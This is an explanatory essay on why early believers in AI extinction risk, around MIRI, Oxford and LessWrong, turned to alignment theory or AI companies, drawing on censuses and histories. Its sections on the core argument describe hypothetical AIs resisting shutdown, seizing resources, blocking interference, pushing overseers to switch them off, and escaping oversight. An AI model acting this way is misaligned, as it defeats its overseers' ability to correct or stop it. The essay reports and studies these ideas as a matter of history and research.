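# Why early believers in AI extinction risk became alignment theorists or founded AI companies

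## The first people to take AI extinction risk seriously, 2000 to 2015

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future. Writers and scientists had raised the possibility now and then since the nineteenth century. After 2000 a small number of people began to organise their lives around it. They set up institutes and argued on blogs and at conferences, and by the end of 2015 a few hundred people shared their belief. Many of the best known did theoretical research on how to make such an AI safe, or founded or joined companies that were building it. Few went into politics, law or public campaigning. These were strange choices for people who feared a technology, and explaining them has to begin with what these people believed and when they came to believe it.

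Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Alignment research includes studying how to keep a system from resisting being switched off. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, for example by getting one to win more games of Go. The two overlap, because an assistant that does what its user means is also a better product. "Early advocates" here means people who, before the end of 2015, argued in public that AI is an existential risk or acted on that belief.

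### The core argument

Early advocates differed over details, but their reasoning usually went something like this:

1. Researchers may one day build a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, including the design of better machines.
2. Such a machine will pursue whatever goals it has, and intelligence alone does not make those goals humane or sensible.
3. Specifying a good goal is very hard, and a slightly wrong goal in the hands of a very capable machine can have terrible results.
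4. Almost any goal gives the machine a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep people from changing the goal.
5. If the machine is by then more capable than its overseers, they may have no way to stop it, so the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it answers an objection newcomers often raise, that a truly intelligent machine would see that a foolish goal is foolish. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells his best-known illustration, in which a superintelligent system has the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, inhabitants included, into a paperclip factory,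 and it blocks interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Limiting the task does not obviously help. A system told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting, and even to convert the planet into counting equipment.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would develop the same "drives" to preserve themselves and acquire resources, since a machine that no longer exists cannot achieve anything and more resources help with most projects. The expected conflict with humans comes from these drives. The Singularity Institute, the organisation at the centre of the early scene, described the danger as indifference rather than malice, because people need scarce resources to live and an AI may use those resources for something else. The argument also does not require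 the machine to be conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who both worked at the institute, pointed to chess programs, which pursue a goal effectively with no inner life.

Nate Soares and colleagues examined an off switch as a remedy for a machine that maximises a numerical score, or utility. As Burden and colleagues summarise the result, the machine has a reason to resist being switched off if that scores lower than carrying on, and a reason to make its overseers press the button if it scores higher. If the designers make the machine indifferent between the two, it has a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

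Much of this assumes a machine that maximises a score. Burden and colleagues leave open whether an advanced AI would behave that way, noting that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously do so. Some early advocates had doubts too. Katja Grace, who met the community in its first decade and now runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, discussed several in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. She said superhuman systems might not be strongly goal-directed, or their goals might not be bad by human standards, and systems that learn from data may be fairly good at working out what people really want.

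The wording of the argument also affects what a believer would do about it. If the danger is a badly specified goal, the natural response is to learn how to specify goals well, which is work for mathematicians, philosophers and programmers. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) objected in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that the literature treated superintelligence as a technical problem rather than a political one, and did not question the economic system producing AI. His objection has merit, because the argument's five steps don't rule out the conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence.

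### Forerunners

In an 1863 essay, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and urged people to destroy every one of them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins its timeline of early ideas with this essay. Muehlhauser compiled the timeline to correct the impression that a few great men had thought of everything.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came much closer to the modern argument. He lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* printed a version the next May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started from checkers programs, which could already beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of practice. He worried that a machine may finish acting before anyone understands what it is doing. He also worried that machines would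 follow their instructions too literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a machine that had learned war from a war game might win by the game's scoring at the cost of the country. He wrote that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

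I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and later adds that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. By 1970 Good was more cautious. He argued that cutting the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

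Late in life, Good changed his mind. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat obtained a biographical note that Good had written for an award in 1998. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from holding the machines back. The next generation started with much the same mixture of hope that the machine would save humanity and fear that it would destroy it.

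### The institutes, the blogs and the summits

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence makes technical progress too fast for people to follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word in a 1993 essay that mentioned human extinction as one possible result. The institute first aimed to build advanced AI and hasten its arrival. Some years later it gave up that aim and worked on the dangers of AI instead. Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when this happened, though Yudkowsky regards most of his writing from before 2002 as obsolete. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Under that name it pursued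 a programme of mathematical research.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, with AI prominent among the threats. People around the two institutes already talked on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology that dated from 1991. Much of that discussion then moved to public blogs. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias from 2006, and Yudkowsky's essays there on how to think clearly became the foundation of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The community that grew around the two blogs came to call itself the rationalists. Its members did not all agree about AI. Hanson doubted that one machine would suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his exchanges with Yudkowsky.

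From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky started it at Stanford with the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it. The conference therefore brought together people who were worried about advanced AI and people who were eager for it.

Grace's recollections in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* show how few people were worried at the time. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky because she was deciding how best to use her life and wanted a clearer account of why his plan was good. While travelling, she met a handful of believers in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of whom argued strongly that she should put AI ahead of causes such as climate change. The next year, still not very convinced, she stayed with them for a few months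 and argued about it a lot. She remembers about twenty such people in the South Bay, the southern end of the region, and many more who commented on the blogs.

That figure is one participant's memory of one place, and it leaves out Oxford and nearly everyone online, but it is still a credible indication of scale. In a 2026 column for The Irish Times, Mark O'Connell, a sceptical outsider who interviewed people in this circle for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017), recalled a "small but vocal" group with Bostrom as its figurehead.

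Once convinced of the risk, Grace began a philosophy doctorate in 2011, hoping to qualify for a job at a place like Bostrom's institute. In 2013 she spent a semester at MIRI measuring how fast algorithms improve, and in 2014 she joined its staff and co-founded AI Impacts. Most people around her thought the danger was at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether it was futile to work on it so early. She looked for precedents in the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering, and in the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research secret.

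She wrote the chronology to rebut the common belief that the heads of AI companies invented the idea of extinction risk to advertise their products. The dates show that this is false, because the institutes of 2000 and 2005 are older than DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony available at openparliament.ca. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that companies now profit from talk of extinction risk, which could be true even though they did not invent the idea.

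### Wider recognition, 2012 to 2015

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where money and careers do the most good, developed alongside the Oxford institute. Toby Ord, a philosopher on Bostrom's staff, had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism shared the institute's office. Grace recalls that speakers at a weekend gathering of the Centre in 2013 debated whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause, and that the audience's views shifted, on balance, towards extinction risk.

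Established scientists were changing their minds as well. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astrophysicist Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. But in 2012 he joined the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with AI as its main topic. Neural networks, a technique several decades old, began a run of successes that same year, first in recognising images and soon in playing Atari games.

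Attention then grew quickly, and Pueyo dates its growth almost month by month. In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned readers not to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Tallinn, took up the subject that spring. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July, gathered the arguments into one book and became a bestseller. In October Elon Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat. The subject no longer seemed impossibly remote to specialists. In a survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040.

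In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico, brought early advocates together with leading AI researchers. Grace, who attended, noticed the larger numbers and more prominent names. Many AI experts then signed an open letter that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, but didn't ask for limits on what anyone might build. Musk gave $10 million for such research.

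### The careers open to a believer

A believer in these years had roughly six kinds of work to choose from. The people most readily associated with each kind became famous, which skews the picture. Someone who read LessWrong in 2010, found the argument convincing and went on working as an accountant left little trace. The early Extropians archive is private by agreement among its subscribers, and participants wrote much of the history themselves. Muehlhauser hoped that a fuller account of how many people had contributed would reduce "hero worship". Later statements can also make people look like early believers when they may not have been. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recalls that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run three of the largest AI companies, signed a public warning about extinction in May 2023, but that does not establish what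 they believed in 2010. The claim that "many" early advocates became theorists or founders therefore describes only the visible members of the group.

| Career | What it involved | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematics and philosophy aimed at making a superintelligence safe | Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI); Nick Bostrom (Future of Humanity Institute) |
| Founding a company | Building advanced AI oneself, in the hope of doing it more safely than others | Shane Legg (DeepMind); Elon Musk (OpenAI) |
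| Joining a company | Research on the staff of an AI developer | Paul Christiano (OpenAI); Victoria Krakovna (DeepMind) |
| Grant-making | Paying for other people's research and institutes | Jaan Tallinn (private donor); Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation) |
| Policy | Work in or near government | Jason Matheny (Future of Humanity Institute, then IARPA, a US intelligence research agency) |
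| Campaigning | Warning the public through books, films and open letters | James Barrat (*Our Final Invention*); Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) |

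## Who joined the community, and how its make-up narrowed its strategies

Early advocates may have chosen these careers because they were already the kind of people who do theory or start companies. The argument about extinction circulated in places that attracted young programmers, mathematicians and philosophers, but few lawyers, officials or political organisers. People like that tend to see a technical problem and look for technical work. There is good evidence about who joined, but it is much harder to show that the group's make-up caused its strategy, because the argument that drew technical people in was itself technical.

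### How people found the community

The earliest members came through transhumanism, a movement that hopes people will use technology to become more than human. Campos and Schiff describe close ties between the movement and both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Bostrom talked with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*. Subscribers to such lists expected technology to transform human life and mostly wanted it to, and people who disliked the idea of thinking machines had little reason to subscribe. The first audience for the extinction argument was therefore largely people who hoped somebody would build a superintelligence, provided it was safe.

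The blogs reached far more people, though reading them took stamina. In *Rat Traps*, an essay on the genre, Han describes long walls of text, small treatises on decision theory (the study of how an ideal agent would choose), cartoon guides to a theorem of mathematical logic, and comment sections where readers could typeset equations. Most of the blogs had no institution behind them, and Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school. Han found the blogs in 2015, having read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which mixes logic with art and music, as a teenager. Han calls the book a "conversion experience" and admits to being a cliché of a reader because of it.

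In the 2012 edition of LessWrong's regular census, 22 per cent of respondents said they had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, 24 per cent had clicked a link on another blog, and 22 per cent had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long fan fiction about a Harry who thinks like a scientist. Only 12 per cent had come through a friend. The year before, only one of 1,090 respondents had heard of the site in a class at school. A quarter of the 2012 respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences, as readers called Yudkowsky's essays. So the typical recruit read alone, at length and for pleasure about probability and the philosophy of mind.

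Effective altruism also brought people into the community in the 2010s, particularly through student groups. It attracted people who cared about poverty or animals and were willing to compare causes by calculation, and it reached many of them as they were choosing a career. Campos and Schiff trace its moral outlook to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing.

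### A young, male and mathematical readership

The 2011 census drew more than six times as many responses as the first one in 2009, yet most results moved by only a point or two, because the site was attracting people similar to its existing members. The 1,195 people who responded in 2012 had a mean age of 28. Of these, 89 per cent were men, 85 per cent were white and not Hispanic, 55 per cent lived in the United States, and 41 per cent were students. Computing and mathematics were especially common among the professions they gave.

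| Profession, 2012 LessWrong census | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (practical) | 344 | 29.0% |
| Mathematics | 109 | 9.2% |
| Engineering | 98 | 8.3% |
| Computing (academic) | 72 | 6.1% |
| Physics | 66 | 5.6% |
| Finance or economics | 65 | 5.5% |
| Computing (AI) | 39 | 3.3% |
| Philosophy | 36 | 3.0% |
| Social science other than economics and psychology | 24 | 2.0% |
| Law | 21 | 1.8% |

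Computing, mathematics, engineering and physics together account for about 61 per cent. Almost one in ten readers had already started a company, and another 36 per cent were planning to or considering it. Those who took an online personality test scored, on average, at about the 30th percentile for extraversion, which would be a disadvantage in a movement that needed canvassers. But only 454 people took the test, and the census organiser did not trust its results.

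Libertarians were a minority in the community, contrary to the stereotype. In 2012, 36 per cent of respondents called themselves liberal, 30 per cent libertarian, 28 per cent socialist and 3 per cent conservative. A reader who analysed 822 responses from 2011 found that libertarians were more common among the longest-standing members, and suspected this was a legacy of Overcoming Bias. Han reports that the libertarian share was down to about 20 per cent in a 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, another blog from the same circle. Even in 2012, nearly two-thirds of respondents belonged to political traditions that are usually comfortable with regulating industry, so if the community distrusted politics, party allegiance was not the main reason.

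Their ethics were more unusual. About 62 per cent were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, compared with 24 per cent in a survey of 931 people, mostly academic philosophers and philosophy graduate students. A consequentialist who believes in extinction risk has a strong reason to choose the career that lowers it most, but consequentialism alone does not determine which career that is.

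The censuses are also seriously limited as evidence about early advocates, because they describe the audience from which many advocates came. The few hundred who acted on the argument about AI risk may have differed from that audience. In the 2012 census, only 13.5 per cent of respondents chose an unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, while 23 per cent chose an engineered pandemic and 14.5 per cent chose environmental collapse. About half of the respondents had never posted or commented, and at least three-quarters of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing to the Singularity Institute or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

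Enthusiasm for radical technology may have gone together with a background in computing. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* shows that respondents who worked with computers were more interested than others in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, while those in biology and neuroscience were less interested.

Later surveys of effective altruists show more division. In 2022, the people most involved in the movement gave higher priority to AI and pandemics, and lower priority to global poverty, than less involved people did. A 2024 survey covered alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who spent at least five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. Roughly 30 per cent of these effective altruists welcomed the movement's shift towards protecting the long-term future and 35 per cent did not,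 although they had predicted that their peers would be keener. The researchers who ran the two surveys argued over whether these results conflict, since the samples and question wording differed. Neither survey shows whether deep involvement made people care about AI or whether caring about AI drew them in more deeply.

### From skills to strategies

The make-up of a group can narrow its strategies by limiting what its members know how to do. A mathematics student who became convinced of the risk in 2010 could immediately start on a problem about idealised reasoners, and a friend who programmed could apply to an AI company or found one. They would probably not have known how a bill gets through a committee, or had friends who did. Among some 1,200 respondents to the census, 21 were in law. Political work would have looked vague and slow to the student and her friend, partly because nobody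 around them could describe it in detail.

Han offers some support for this. Some rationalists wrote about politics in close detail, but others ended up redesigning society from scratch, which Han thinks is common among scientists and engineers when they first take up the subject. Han also complains that many of the bloggers read the same few books and one another. A strategy that nobody in the circle knew well would have had trouble getting serious attention.

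The community's skills fit its strategies only loosely, however. Only 39 respondents in 2012 worked in AI, while 46 worked for a government, though a government employee may be a physicist or a soldier who knows nothing about legislation. Campos and Schiff report a similar criticism that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute treated the alignment of AGI as an extremely hard technical problem, although only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Many early advocates therefore chose work that they still had to learn. They shared a confidence in abstract reasoning, which explains an early preference for theory better than it explains the later moves into companies that train neural networks.

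### How the technical focus sustained itself

Shazeda Ahmed, who had previously studied technology companies and the state in China, led a qualitative study of how this community holds together. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday, she and her colleagues treat the overlapping circles around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed the practices in four places where the community does its work.

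The first mechanism they identify is online community-building, which includes web forums and career advice. A newcomer can find the argument, people who believe it and job suggestions in the same few places. Another is forecasting, in which members put probabilities and dates on future events. They give high standing to people who do this well, so a newcomer soon learns to discuss a distant danger in numbers. Members' confidence did not always match their accuracy. When the 2012 census asked readers for Thomas Bayes's birth year, those who felt about 50 per cent sure of their answer were right 17 per cent of the time. Research papers then turn the worry into problems that other people can take up, and prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions that the sponsors consider important.

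Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the result with an imaginary computer science undergraduate. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. They then take a job at a company that builds large language models and read safety papers in the evenings. Each step makes sense given the one before, but nobody suggests an alternative such as law school.

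Ahmed is a critic of the field, and the notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing. Her account of the mechanisms can be right whether or not the urgency is justified. It explains how a technical focus persisted, but it is weaker on the early years because it describes a field that already had large donors and training programmes. The paper also deliberately leaves out other communities, although every academic discipline has forums, papers, career advice and prizes of some kind. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed and her co-researchers worked, announced a companion project on how alignment researchers do their jobs, which is closer to the question of why they do technical work at all.

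The editors of the journal issue that carried the paper emphasize money more. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes their view that the wealth, power and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. On that view, funders' preferences matter more than those of ordinary members. But this explains little about the first decade, when the Singularity Institute depended on gifts from a small circle of donors and mainstream computer science ignored it.

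### The people or the argument?

The most serious alternative to this explanation is that the argument itself leads to technical work, whoever hears it, because it stresses badly specified goals. A treaty might give people more time, but they would still have to solve the problem. On this account, lawyers who accepted the same premises would also have recommended hiring mathematicians.

Bostrom is the best evidence for the rival explanation. He had no product to build, and he too concluded that the world needed technical research on controlling a superintelligence. But he had spent years on the same mailing lists as Yudkowsky, so the two did not reach their views independently. The forerunners are no better as a test, since Wiener was a mathematician and Good a statistician. Nearly everyone who developed the argument had a mathematical or philosophical bent, and other people might have framed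 the danger differently from the start. Outsiders such as the ecologist Pueyo and the filmmaker Barrat did respond differently, which fits the idea that training affects strategy, but such cases are too few to be strong evidence.

Researchers in AI ethics are a larger comparison group. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace that field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its members study harms such as biased hiring software, and they tend to recommend regulation, stronger institutions and giving the people affected a say in design. This combination of different training and different strategies is what the make-up explanation predicts. The field has also had results. Campos and Schiff note that government AI strategies now routinely include long sections on ethics.

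The two groups also worry about different things. A biased hiring system already exists and has identifiable victims, and a court can order a company to stop using it. In 2008 superintelligence did not exist, so there was no system for a court to stop. The groups' strategies could differ because of their training or because of the problems they worry about, and comparing the groups cannot separate these explanations. A fair test would need a sizeable group of lawyers or sociologists who believed in extinction risk before 2015, and there were hardly any.

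The contrast in strategy is also less sharp than it seems. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers, artists and activists, and found that some AI ethics work had also moved towards quantification and automation while facing attacks on ethics as an obstacle to progress. If people with such varied backgrounds also drift towards technical methods, the culture of computing may be pulling everyone in that direction. The border between AI ethics and AI safety is also partly a matter of choice. If AI safety includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, then bias research qualifies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

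Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research have grown. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the smaller set. By their measure, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. A safety researcher was connected to 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were assigned at random.

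The separation is real, but some of the study's figures make it look greater than it is. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors carried 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller read as a sign that the connection is fragile. With random labels the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Also, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had published work matching keywords from both fields. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, and it starts in 2020. It cannot show what first separated the two groups.

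Campos and Schiff compare efforts against AI risk with the climate and animal-welfare movements. Those movements presented their causes early on as social problems, and ordinary people could take part by protesting or eating less meat. The AI risk community presented its cause mainly as a set of research problems, even though it believed that everyone's life was at stake, and this left the public with nothing to do. Campos and Schiff call it an elite-led project with no mass membership to write to politicians. They add that its dependence on a few wealthy donors left it exposed when one of them, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was disgraced. They also say it lacked a radical wing whose demands could make moderate ones look reasonable, although researchers disagree about how often that effect helps.

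Their best example is Henry Spira, an American animal campaigner with very little money. Spira threatened the public image of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's while talking regularly with their employees, and he won concrete changes. A campaigner against AI risk could now copy his method, because a handful of well-known companies build the most capable systems. The method was of little use in 2005, when there was no AGI company to embarrass and no photograph of the harm. Who the early advocates were partly explains why they relied on experts, but the state of the technology would have hampered anyone who tried to start a mass campaign.

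The community's later history is a more useful test, since the problem and many of the people stayed the same. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public began to pay attention, major funders quickly increased their spending on policy, and some members began campaigning for a pause in AI development. Strategy could not have changed so fast if the community's make-up had rigidly fixed it. But new people were also arriving, and Campos and Schiff observe that the largest AI safety protest movement remained very small and consisted overwhelmingly of experts. The members' backgrounds seem to have affected how they did politics more than whether they did it once an opportunity appeared.

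Causation could also run the other way. A community that describes its cause as a technical problem will attract people who like technical problems, and they will go on describing it that way. The censuses show the resulting membership, but not whether the technical framing or the technical members came first. The most defensible reading is that the argument made technical work look necessary, while the group's make-up kept anyone from asking very hard whether it was sufficient.

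### Working outside academia

The community built most of its institutions outside the universities, and in 2025 and 2026 its members and observers argued about what it had lost by doing so. At first it had little choice, because a young researcher in 2010 would have waited years for a computer science department to approve of alignment as a subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

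Independence had benefits. Researchers could post an idea on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, and get detailed criticism quickly, whereas even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Non-profits could study questions that neither companies nor government funders would have paid for. People who knew and trusted one another also shared information freely, which helps when the field is small and its members think time is short.

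The main drawback is weaker scrutiny. Krueger found that researchers outside academia gave three reasons for not publishing at the usual conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. People in natural language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own ends, with experiments fifty years ago in which scientists persuaded themselves that apes had learned language. These researchers take the danger seriously but worry that a small set of like-minded authors will see what they expect to see. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, so this criticism comes from a source fairly close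 to the community.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent. He also describes limited independent verification as a habit of mainstream AI research, but he coded no mainstream papers for comparison. The pilot therefore suggests that alignment research is poorly checked, but does not show whether working outside academia is the cause.

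Insularity also hurt the community politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned, suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. The community's hiring habits do not help to build one. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. That is a sensible way to fill a post quickly, but it tends to produce a team much like the last one. Even so, more newcomers are trying to enter the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and government money overtook philanthropy around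 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong.

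## Why the first career was theoretical research

The Singularity Institute began as a project to build an advanced AI and came to mathematics indirectly. In 2000 its founders said their mission was to create a "Friendly", self-improving artificial intelligence. By "Friendly", Yudkowsky meant that the AI would have humane goals and keep them as it rewrote its own code. At first he expected such goals to come almost automatically with intelligence. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute's own later account, attributes its early hurry to the assumption that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. If that were true, safety research would have little point, and delay would postpone the AI's help.

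Yudkowsky abandoned this assumption over the next few years, and MIRI dates its turn to the alignment problem to about 2003. By then he had learned how hard it was to design humane goals deliberately. In an October 2013 conversation (MIRI, 2014), he recalled repeatedly inventing a theory of Friendly AI and then seeing why it would fail. After about ten rounds he arrived at his 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, which by 2013 he also considered "crap".

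Yudkowsky kept the rest of the founding plan. He still expected one superintelligence to settle the future and thought a small team might build it. If most such machines would be disastrous, somebody had to build a safe one before anybody built an unsafe one. He wanted it to pursue "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In a video that appeared online in 2011, he said that someone had to do this work and that "'Someone' is us". He described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one.

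The institute's theorists therefore intended to build AI themselves, and theory was the first stage of that project. The same people were expected to do the theory first and the building afterward, although theorists and company founders later came to look like opposites.

For years the institute also divided its effort between theory and other work. Its strategic plan for 2011 listed research alongside recruiting, the Singularity Summit and LessWrong. In April 2013, after consulting more than twenty advisers, MIRI narrowed its work to research. The Center for Applied Rationality had already taken over the training in clear thinking, and Singularity University had acquired the Summit. MIRI cut back its public outreach to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

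### What had to be true for theory to be the best work

Theoretical research was the obvious choice only for someone who also held several other beliefs. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, defended most of those beliefs in the 2013 conversation.

They expected Good's intelligence explosion to be a sudden takeoff, which Yudkowsky called "foom", over before anyone could respond. He told his visitors that he would have been much more optimistic about civilisation coping if he had expected a series of AI disasters of growing size, which people could plot on neat charts. With a gradual takeoff, companies and governments could have learned from each accident, and a believer in 2005 could sensibly have trained for regulation or safety engineering. So far, the takeoff has looked more gradual than they expected. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, an alignment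 researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, judges that events have vindicated Paul Christiano's forecast of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky predicted. But nobody has yet seen the last stretch to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky feared most.

They also thought there would be no second try. If an AI behaves well in ten thousand simulated tests, that is good evidence of how it will behave in the next test under the same conditions. But once an AI can rewrite itself or outwit its overseers, it is in conditions that no earlier test covered. Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can only do this by making people happy, so its makers are pleased with it. Once it is strong enough to manufacture smiley faces directly, it covers the world with them.

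Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student there, found this implausible. They thought an AI with such a crude idea of happiness would fail at ordinary tasks long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference between happiness and a smiley face, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. A machine can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but pursuing the wrong goal produces no such error signal. This is a good reply to the charge that the imagined AI is stupid, but it leaves open how likely programmers are to overlook such a goal.

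If people could count on a second try, they could make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe, by building, testing and repairing. Yudkowsky has never conceded that they can count on one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he asked only for an AGI that could carry out one decisive engineering task without almost certainly killing everyone, and did not require proofs or perfect values. He thought the field was not on course to build even such an AGI.

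Researchers also had nothing suitable to experiment on, because no system in 2005 or 2013 resembled an AGI closely enough for its failures to teach much about how an AGI might fail. If such a system had existed, the natural job would have been experimental work in a laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, agreed that no such system existed but, unlike Yudkowsky, concluded that people should leave many of the hardest problems until they had better AI to study and to help them. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Yudkowsky replies that AI may develop faster than anyone would like, which may leave no time to use the better tools once they exist.

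Nobody knew which methods would produce an AGI, either. A student who mastered one learning algorithm in 2005 might have found it obsolete ten years later, whereas a theorem about any ideal reasoner would not go out of date. As late as 2013, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". If the early advocates had known that larger neural networks would lead the field, they could have studied neural networks directly, as researchers in prosaic alignment later did.

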